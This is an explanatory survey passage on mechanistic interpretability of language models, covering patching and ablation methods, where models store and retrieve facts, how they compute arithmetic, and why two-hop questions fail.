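# Using mechanistic understanding to make language models smaller, easier to edit and less prone to hallucination

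## What does it mean to locate a computation inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numerical weights, and nobody decides in advance what any weight is for. Interpretability is the study of what such networks learn and how they produce their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the branch that examines a model's internal computations and weights in relation to its behavior, whereas a behavioral test covers only inputs and outputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to turning a compiled program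 back into readable source code.

Much of this research tries to locate the parts of a network that produce a particular behavior, such as completing a sentence with the right city. An engineer who knows which parts a task depends on might delete the rest, or change a fact in the place where the model stores it. Engineers might also use signals from inside the model to detect answers that have no basis.

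### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "Eiffel" may become two or three tokens. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each entry in the vocabulary. That row becomes the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a vector that each layer updates, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

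Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and both add their output to the stream. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalization, the update is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the attention output and $f_i^{l}$ is the MLP output. Because every step is an addition, the final vector equals the original embedding plus everything the layers added along the way. Researchers can therefore ask how much each addend moved the answer, although the addends are not independent, since later components take the output of earlier ones as input.

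The attention part consists of heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value at each position. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is $\mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. Softmax makes these weights positive and scales them to sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the head copies from, and the values and output matrix determine what it copies.

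An MLP block processes each position separately:

$$f = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h')$$

Here $h'$ is the stream after the attention step and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. One row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ make up a neuron. The input weights determine which vectors activate the neuron, and the output weights determine what it adds to the stream, so many researchers treat these pairs as the keys and values of a memory. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Newer models often add a gate to the block or split it into several "experts", but attention and MLP blocks keep the same roles.

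At the last position, above the word "of", the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens is a common shortcut that applies the same matrix to vectors from the middle layers. It lists the tokens that score highest at those layers, though Rai and colleagues warn that this evidence is only correlational.

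This layout limits where the answer can come from. The token "of" doesn't identify a landmark, and MLP blocks never combine positions, so information about the Eiffel Tower can reach the last position only through attention heads. Only experiments can show whether the heads copy "Paris", already retrieved at the position of "Tower", or just the identity of the landmark, with "Paris" still to be retrieved.

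### Patching and ablation

Activation patching is the main experiment of this kind. An activation is any value or vector that the model computes while processing an input, and patching replaces one with its value from a different run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the steps in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on one and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the other prompt, replaces one activation with its saved value, and measures how much the output changes. In a full sweep, the researcher repeats this for every component of interest.

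Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run) and 0.1 on "The Colosseum is in the city of" (the corrupted run). The researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces the output of one MLP block, at the last token of the landmark's name, with its value from the clean run. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.5, the patch has restored (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5, or half of the effect.

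That half refers only to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts call for a city, so a component that makes the answer a city rather than a country acts the same way in both runs, and this patch cannot reveal it. To find that component, a researcher would patch between prompts containing "is in the city of" and "is in the country of".

The shares of different components also need not add up to 100%. A late component's output depends on earlier components, so patching it carries over their contributions too. If the researcher overwrites the entire residual stream at the last position after the last layer, the restored share is 100% for any fact in any model, because the output depends only on that vector. This result therefore doesn't show where the fact came from.

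The apparent size of an effect also depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or logits. If the model in the example could choose only between Paris and Rome, its three probabilities would correspond to differences between the two logits of about +2.2, −2.2 and 0, so the patch would restore half on the logit scale too. But a component that always adds 2 to this difference would raise the probability of "Paris" from 0.10 to 0.45 if the difference started at −2.2, and from 0.90 to about 0.985 if it started at +2.2. The same contribution to the logits would therefore appear as 35 percentage points in the first case and fewer than 9 in the second.

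For this reason Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. They give an example from GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, using nearly the same Eiffel Tower prompt. A modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 appears as a jump in probability. But the logit difference can also mislead, because the corrupted run likely starts with a high probability on the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the model can then lower that answer's logit, which raises the logit difference and looks like a success.

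Denoising, used in the example, copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a later component works only if it gets correct input from both A and B. Denoising A alone then doesn't restore the behavior, because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks it. If correct input from either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behavior, but noising only one doesn't break it.

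Ablation removes a component or fixes its output to see what fails. The simplest version sets the output to zero. But the later layers may never have received a zero output in training, so a drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the component. Using the component's average output is milder but can fail in the same way. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose average is at the empty center. Using the component's output from another real prompt reduces this problem and amounts to noising. All versions can understate what a component normally does, because other components may compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

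### Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and steering

Each patch or ablation needs its own run of the model, so a complete sweep of a large model takes a lot of compute. Researchers often start with a probe, which takes less. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations of a frozen model. High accuracy shows that the property is recoverable at that point in the model, but not that later layers use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and recommends probing only as a source of hypotheses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a common problem in which a linear probe is accurate, but pushing activations along the same direction fails to change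 the behavior reliably.

Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and the usual explanation is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions in its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a few active features out of a large dictionary:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

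Training minimizes $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the dictionary usually has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Some features never activate, and broad ones can crowd out specific ones.

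People or other language models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it. The labeled features are one workable description of the activations, but there may be others, and the model may not compute in those terms. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatic labels can score well even when the structure they describe is random.

A circuit consists of components and the connections between them. Researchers treat the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and search for a connected set of nodes that reproduces the behavior when they patch or ablate everything else. Elhage and colleagues found a well-known example in small models without MLP blocks. One head copies information about the preceding token to each position, and a later head uses that information to continue a repeated sequence. For example, if "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in the text, the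 model predicts "urs" after "Mr D".

Researchers can estimate each connection's effect from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, and then intervene only on the connections with the largest estimated effects. The result still depends on the choice of prompts, metric and contrast. Some attention heads also make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that omits them can match the full model's score while missing many of the parts that help.

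*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) reviews cases in which an explanation scored well on such checks but gave a wrong causal account, so good scores are weaker evidence than they seem. In one case, patching a single direction within an activation changed the output, although the behavior may not normally depend on that direction.

Steering intervenes on a model's activations to control its behavior rather than to diagnose it. A common method is to average the activations on prompts that show a behavior, subtract the average on prompts that show the opposite, and add a multiple of the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model runs. If the output changes as intended, the vector's direction can influence the behavior at that strength, but the unmodified model may still produce the behavior in other ways. Barez and colleagues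 point out that a direction that turns refusals on or off may not capture everything about how the model represents refusing.

### Four claims about a component

"This block contains the fact" is a much stronger claim than "this block restores the answer". A component may carry a signal, be necessary for a behavior, be sufficient for it, or store the information behind it. A toy model from Heimersheim and Nanda shows the difference between these roles. It completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words.

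| Claim | Typical evidence | What fits it in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Carries a signal | A probe predicts the property from its activations | The head's output, which reveals that "Nobel" came before |
| Necessary | Noising or ablation breaks the behavior | Both word embeddings, the head and the neuron |
| Sufficient | Denoising restores the behavior | The neuron |
| Stores the information | Changing its weights changes this association and spares others | The neuron's input and output weights |

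The head is necessary, but it only moves a word between positions and stores no information about prizes. Saying that a component stores information is a claim about its weights, which stay the same across prompts. Patching and probing examine activations, which the model computes anew for each text, so neither method can show that a component stores information without further evidence. Real models are also much messier than this one, and an association may be spread over many neurons in several layers.

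Joshi and colleagues sort such claims by the kind of evidence they need. Claims about decodability need evidence of an association. Claims about necessity or sufficiency need evidence from interventions, whose effects are usually averaged over a set of prompts. Counterfactual claims, about what would have happened on one particular prompt under a change that nobody made, need still stronger assumptions. Even a correct causal account may not give control over the model, because the success of an intervention also depends on how the rest of the network compensates for it. Barez and colleagues list this among the main limits of the field.

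### From a location to a practical gain

Pruning removes weights, heads or layers from a trained model to save memory or computation. Quantization keeps the weights but stores each one with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. Model editing changes a particular claim in a model's output, such as who holds an office, without retraining the whole model. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported, such as a wrong birthplace for a real person.

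Engineers can use interpretability in this work by changing a component they have located. They might rewrite the weights of an MLP block identified by patching, or delete attention heads whose ablation made no difference. Both changes rely on causal claims, and an edit aimed at where information is stored relies on the most demanding of the four claims, that the component stores the information.

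Reading an internal signal requires much less than changing the computation. If a probe estimates from the activations that an answer is probably false, an application can simply withhold the answer. The signal needs no causal role, but it must remain predictive on texts unlike those the probe was trained on.

Other methods use only an importance score from interpretability research. Suppose that $F$ is the logit of the right answer and $o$ is the output of some component. For a small change $\Delta o$, the change in $F$ is roughly $\nabla_o F \cdot \Delta o$. Removing the component means $\Delta o = -o$, so $\nabla_o F \cdot o$ estimates how much the logit would fall. Researchers use this product to find components worth investigating, and an engineer can use it to decide what to prune without knowing what the component does. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and removing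 a component is often a large change. Scoring by the size of a weight or activation takes even less computation, but Zhang and colleagues caution that a later layer may cancel a large activation.

Researchers should compare any reported gain with a strong baseline, meaning the best simple method for the same job. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) names prompting and fine-tuning as the standard baselines. Researchers should also check for side effects. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should leave the Louvre in Paris, and a pruned model should keep abilities that the benchmark did not cover. Gains also have to hold in realistic use. An edited model has to keep the new fact straight in long answers and when questions are rephrased, and a pruned model has to be tested for speed and memory use, because deleting weights does not always improve either.

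A method can pass all of these tests even if localization contributed nothing to its success. To check, researchers have to repeat the procedure without using the localization finding, for example by applying the same edit to a random layer or deleting the same number of heads by a simpler rule. If the result is just as good, the gain may still be real and useful, but it did not come from knowing where the computation is. The right comparison depends on the use. A probe has to outperform a classifier that sees only the text, and a borrowed score has to outperform other scores, including the size of the weights.

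## Where do language models store and retrieve facts?

Most experiments on factual recall prompt the model with a subject and a relation, and the model must supply the attribute. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the subject is the Eiffel Tower, the relation is location in a city and the attribute is Paris. MLP blocks are a natural place to look for the stored link between subject and attribute, because they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters and their arithmetic resembles a lookup.

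### MLP blocks as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, worked out this resemblance. The output of an MLP block is a sum over its neurons:

$$f = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot h')$$

Here $k_i$ (the key) and $v_i$ (the value) are the input and output weight vectors of neuron $i$. When the incoming vector $h'$ points in a similar direction to the key, the coefficient $m_i$ is large and the block adds a large multiple of the value to the stream. Older memory networks use nearly the same formula, but they apply a softmax that makes the coefficients sum to 1, so increasing one reduces the others. MLP blocks don't have this constraint, so many neurons can be active at once.

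To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. They ran the model on every sentence opening in its training set and collected the 25 openings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 65% to 80% of the openings fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, a neuron's openings often shared only their last word, such as "substitutes". From layer 10 upward, more of the openings shared a topic, such as television shows.

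The evidence about the values is weaker. The researchers multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix to see which token it promotes most, then checked whether that token came next in the text that most activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, and the match rate rose to only 3.5% in the upper ones. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons showed no match. A single neuron also rarely determines a block's output. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the block favored a token that none of its values ranked first.

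These patterns were phrases and topics, and the experiment didn't test for facts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and a 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues still use the formula. The gate in many newer models gives each neuron a second input vector that scales its coefficient, but the block still adds up values in the same way.

### Causal tracing

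*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses causal tracing, a form of denoising, to look for the activations that matter when a model completes a factual sentence. The clean and corrupted runs use the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", but in the corrupted run the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so the model usually can't identify the subject. The researchers then repeat the corrupted run but restore one residual stream vector, at one token and one layer, to its clean value.

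The resulting increase in the probability of "Seattle" is the indirect effect of that vector. The researchers measured it for every token and layer, using 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly. They then restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention separately.

| What the researchers restored | Where | Average gain for the right answer, in percentage points |
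|---|---|---|
| Everything (the clean run) | All positions | 18.6 |
| One residual stream vector | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten consecutive MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the noisy run. Restoring a single vector in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered nearly half of the loss. Meng and colleagues expected late attention to have a strong effect, because the model produces its answer at the last token, but the earlier peak, several words before the model has to answer, was a new finding.

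Restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten at a time. The tracing result therefore points to a range of middle layers rather than one block that contains the fact.

The early peak could also arise because restoring the vector at "Needle" gives the later layers the landmark's identity, which could help even if the fact were stored elsewhere. To test the MLP blocks' role, the researchers restored a vector but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead produced no such gap between lower and higher layers. Restoring the name therefore helps little with the answer unless the middle MLP blocks can process it.

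The pattern was similar, with some exceptions, in models from GPT-2 medium to GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. For a question about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player". Early attention also mattered more in GPT-NeoX and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

Based on these traces, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP blocks take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorized about it, and that attention later copies this information to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

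### The three stages of recall

In GPT-style models, the computation at each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. If middle MLP blocks retrieve information about the Eiffel Tower at the word "Tower", they retrieve the same information whether the rest of the prompt asks for a city, a height or an architect. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the model gets from that information to a particular answer. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model answered correctly.

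In the first stage, the model enriches its representation of the subject. The researchers applied the logit lens to the last subject token and measured the share of the 50 top-scoring tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. When the researchers set the output of ten consecutive early MLP blocks to zero, the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

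In the second stage, the relation reaches the last token. The researchers measured this with attention knockout, which prevents the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in a window of layers. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers. The last token thus receives the relation first and information from the subject afterward.

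In the third stage, attention heads extract the attribute. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. The heads do more than copy the most prominent word from the subject, because just before extraction the right attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, out of about 50,000 tokens. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, "Paris" would typically be one of many associations present at "Tower", and the heads would raise it to the top once information about the relation had reached the last position.

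The heads' weights may also contain part of the fact. Geva and colleagues multiplied each head's value and output matrices with the embedding matrix, which shows roughly which output tokens the head promotes for each input token. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the right attribute was among the ten tokens that at least one head promoted most for a token in the subject's name. These heads could add information about the subject that didn't come from the MLP blocks.

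The evidence for the first stage depends on the logit lens, which is only approximate in early layers. Knockout can also miss information that moved between positions in layers below the blocked window. But the stages fit the results of causal tracing well, and that method tests which activations can restore an answer, whereas knockout tests which connections the model needs.

### Knowledge neurons and their critics

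Another line of work made a much narrower claim about storage. In 2022 Dai and colleagues argued that a fact depends on only two to five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. To score a neuron with activation $\bar{w}$, they added up gradients of the right answer's probability $P$ while the activation rises from zero to its usual value:

$$\alpha = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\gamma$$

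With all other neurons held fixed, this integral equals the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They kept the neurons that scored highly on at least 70% of the prompts, then adjusted that threshold until two to five neurons remained. The small number therefore results partly from the search and is weak evidence about how compactly the model stores facts.

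The search worked just as well on grammar as on facts. In BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, it found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but occurs more often with plural ones. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to appear together rather than a rule of grammar. Across four grammar tests, suppressing the neurons changed only 5.2% of the model's choices at most.

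Niu and colleagues also ran causal traces on grammatical prompts and found that the separation between early MLP blocks and late attention disappeared. They report that many factual traces lack this separation too. They conclude that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, because a model that knows which country a capital belongs to should be able to state the fact in either direction and with synonyms.

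Part of this dispute is about the word "knowledge". Meng and colleagues already accepted that the associations they studied run in one direction, so that a model stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from a sentence that starts with Seattle. An engineer who wants to correct the model's answer about where the Space Needle is still needs to find that one-way link. The grammar results are a stronger objection to the narrow claim about neurons. If the same search finds a few neurons for any regular word pattern, finding a few for a fact is poor evidence that the model has a special place for facts. Removing these neurons has only a weak effect, which also suggests that other neurons carry much of the same information or make up for the loss.

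In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) also questioned whether the search finds the same neurons however a question is phrased, as it should if those neurons store the fact. They located neurons for several phrasings of each fact, then divided the number that appeared for more than one phrasing by the total number of distinct neurons found. If three phrasings give the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {d, e}, only b appears more than once, so the score is 1/5.

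In Llama 3 8B, 77% of the facts fell below a fixed consistency cutoff under all three localization methods, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. These inconsistent facts had an average score of 0.03 in Llama 3 8B. Even the facts above the cutoff averaged less than 0.2, so most of their neurons also appeared for only one phrasing.

Noise in the search could produce such scores, but erasure experiments suggest that noise is probably not the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues set the weights of the neurons found for one phrasing to zero in Llama 3 8B. On that phrasing, erasure succeeded about equally often for inconsistent facts (a score of 0.34) and consistent facts (0.28). On other phrasings, the score was 0.04 for inconsistent facts and 0.30 for consistent ones. For inconsistent facts, the neurons therefore mattered for the phrasing used to find them but very little for other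 phrasings. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings at once raised the score on other phrasings to 0.40, but it also doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

Chen and colleagues kept the idea of knowledge neurons in a weaker form. They propose that neurons are tied to a particular query rather than to a fact, and that attention selects the neurons that fit the wording. This is compatible with the three stages. When two phrasings start with the same subject, the activations at the subject's last token are identical, because later words cannot influence them. Any difference between the neurons found for the two phrasings must therefore come from later positions, or from how later layers use information from the subject's position. A search that scores neurons by their effect on the final answer does not distinguish between the stages.

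### Tests on newer models

In *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Wang and Xu (2025) extended causal tracing to Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They added noise to the subject, the relation or both, in prompts that put either the subject or the relation first. In both orders, early to middle layers were the best place to restore the subject, at its own tokens, and the relation, at its own tokens. With noise on both, only restoring the last token's activations in middle to late layers recovered the answer. This last result follows partly from the architecture, since the model predicts the answer from the last token's final-layer activations, but the other two agree with the three-stage account.

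Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fit the usual pattern less well. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 100 facts for each model. GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B showed the familiar peak in early MLP blocks at the last subject token. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a small DeepSeek model, early attention at that token had a larger effect than the MLP blocks, and most of that effect came from a single layer. The DeepSeek model started out as a Qwen model, so the two are not independent cases.

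Choe and colleagues infer that Qwen models store facts in early attention, but when they kept attention in its corrupted state in a second test, the restored effect hardly fell. They attribute this to a weakness of the test and report that a stronger one, which removes the output of five layers at a time, again points to attention. That test measures how many of the model's top 50 tokens relate to the subject, not whether the model answers correctly.

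Early attention could also matter without storing facts. A name such as "Eiffel Tower" spans several tokens, and only attention can combine them at the last one. Meng and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the early attention effects in GPT-NeoX and GPT-J, which have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL across which to spread this step. If the same is true of Qwen, the traces would show where the model combines the name's tokens, and later MLP blocks could still supply the fact.

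The tests so far have also covered only models with undivided MLP blocks (GPT-2 XL, GPT-NeoX, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and the small Qwen models). In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to only a few of many smaller blocks, called experts, and it might send the same name to different experts when the phrasing changes. The tests therefore cannot show whether such a model stores one copy of a fact or several.

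### A route of recall or a storage address

There is fairly strong evidence that when GPT-style models answer short prompts correctly, information about the subject builds up at the end of its name, largely through MLP blocks, and attention later brings the relevant part to the prompt's last token. Llama and Mistral models appear to work similarly, but researchers still dispute the first steps in Qwen models.

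Most of these experiments changed only activations, so they cannot show where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues also rewrote weights at the traced site, which changed the model's answers. But as Geva and colleagues point out, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits at other sites can change a fact too. This makes sense if recall depends on several matrices. An MLP block writes a direction into the residual stream at "Tower", and an attention head's matrices turn that direction into "Paris". Changing either the block or the head could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the original fact was stored only at the edited site.

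## Where do arithmetic and step-by-step reasoning happen, and can those parts be improved?

A model can memorize that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris as a single link between a name and a city. Sums are harder to store this way because the numbers from 0 to 99 already form 10,000 ordered pairs, and adding a digit to each number multiplies the count by 100. A model that adds reliably therefore probably works out at least part of the answer from the numbers themselves. Questions that chain several facts pose a similar problem, because no training text covers every combination.

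### How the operands reach the answer

In 2023 Stolfo and colleagues intervened on the activations of several models to trace how they process arithmetic prompts. They concluded that attention carries information about the operands and the operator to the last token, where MLP blocks in later layers turn it into a result. In factual recall, the main MLP contribution comes earlier, at the end of the subject's name, before attention moves information to the last token.

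In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) looked for the individual attention heads that move information about the numbers. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each. For addition, they generated 10,000 sentences such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" and kept those that the model completed correctly. They paired each with a sentence that has the same structure but requires no calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". Then they replaced one head's output at the last position with its value from the second sentence, held the other heads fixed, and measured how far the logit of the right answer fell.

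Fewer than 5% of the attention heads made much difference. The strongest, in layer 12, lowered the logit by 14%, and most of the others were in layers 12 to 17. MLP blocks below layer 17 had almost no effect, while later ones changed the logit by about 10%.

The researchers then ablated the important heads by replacing their outputs with their average over the sentences without a calculation. Accuracy fell by around 70%, compared with about 2% or less when they ablated random heads. On SVAMP, a set of short word problems, it fell from 34.7% to 11.8%. The score on humanities questions barely changed (42.9% before, 42.6% after), so the ablation didn't simply break the model.

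Some of these heads attend mostly to numbers, and others to operators such as "+" or "minus". Zhang and colleagues next measured how closely the change made by each MLP block matches each digit's unembedding vector. For "4 + 3 =", the closest digits were 3 and 4 at layers 17 and 19, then 6 and 1 at layers 20 and 21, and finally 7 at several layers from 22 onward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model approaches the answer gradually, but this is a single example, and similarity to a digit's vector is only correlational evidence. Llama 2 also writes numbers one digit at a time, so these tests show little about how a model produces a multi-digit number in one step.

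Longer word problems depend on some of the same heads. When the researchers repeated the search on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, six of the ten most important heads were the same as before. Removing those six cut accuracy by 56% on the simple sums and 52% on GSM8K. Removing the other four, which attend mostly to ordinary words, cut accuracy by 2% on the simple sums and 26% on GSM8K. Solving word problems therefore seems to require the arithmetic heads plus others that help the model process the text.

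### Three accounts of addition

To explain how late MLP blocks combine the numbers, Nikankin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models use a "bag of heuristics". In their account, a small share of MLP neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the logits of the answers that fit it. Suppose one neuron responds when the sum is in the nineties and another when it ends in 5, and each adds 1 to the logits of all matching answers. For 36 + 59, the logit of 95 rises by 2 and those of 94 and 85 by only 1, so the correct answer gets the largest boost even though no single neuron has added the numbers.

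*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes something similar in the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained a substitute for these layers that splits attention into many heads, few of which are active at once, and plotted each head's activity for all 100 × 100 pairs of operands. Each arithmetic head fetched certain operands according to several unrelated rules.

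Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed a more uniform method, based on trigonometry. They found that several models represent a number $n$ partly by its size and partly by its position on circles of different periods $T$:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

On a circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a point. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, which a network can do through identities such as $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$. For 36 + 59, the last digits 6 and 9 are at 216° and 324°. These add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the angle for 5. On a circle with period 100, 36 and 59 are at 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is the angle for 95.

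The third account comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced this same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLP blocks with a trained approximation made of sparse, more readable features, and followed how the features influenced one another. Two paths ran in parallel:

1. One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined features for "about 36" and "about 60" and arrived at a sum somewhere near 92.
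2. The other path worked out the last digit. It combined features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and arrived at a sum ending in 5.
3. Later features combined the two results. The numbers ending in 5 around there are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92.

The estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum, because numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart and the right one will then be the closest. The model also doesn't have to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate of the total already includes it.

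In all three accounts, the model combines several partial descriptions of the answer, and in none does it use the method taught in school. The accounts also overlap. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in the first account, but its activity also repeats with period 10, as expected under the second. An imprecise angle on the circle of period 100 could provide the rough estimate in the third.

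The disagreement is about whether the parts form a general procedure. If the neurons jointly add angles, the method should work for any pair of numbers that the model represents accurately. If they are separate patterns learned from frequent examples, accuracy should be uneven and should drop where few patterns apply. The studies also used different models and tools, and a tool designed to find neurons with simple patterns is more likely to detect those than a rotation spread over many neurons. Each account may be right about part of the computation, or about different models.

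If a model adds using a general procedure, an engineer could repair its addition of larger numbers by strengthening that procedure in one place, but if it relies on many separate heuristics, the engineer would have to add or correct many of them.

### Why two-hop questions fail

Completing the sentence "The head of state of the country where ORLAN holds citizenship is" requires two lookups, first from the artist ORLAN to France and then from France to its president. Researchers call this a two-hop question. "France" doesn't appear in the prompt, so a model that answers immediately has to retrieve it inside the network and then use it to look up the president.

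Models often fail to combine two facts even when they know both. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, cite earlier work that put the failure rate at about 40% for questions whose parts the model can answer separately. They studied such failures in Llama 2 7B and OpenAlpaca 3B. In a sample of 200 questions, the most common error, at 36%, was to stop after the first hop and give the intermediate answer. In another 12%, the model took a shortcut. For example, when asked for the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia, it answered "Italy", apparently because he was Italian, instead of going from football to England.

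In 14% of the sample, the answer to the first step seemed to come too late. The prompt "The capital city of the country where 'Work from Home' originated is" should lead to the United States and then to Washington, but the model answered "Los Angeles" or "New York". When Li and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last token, "United States" appeared only in the final layer.

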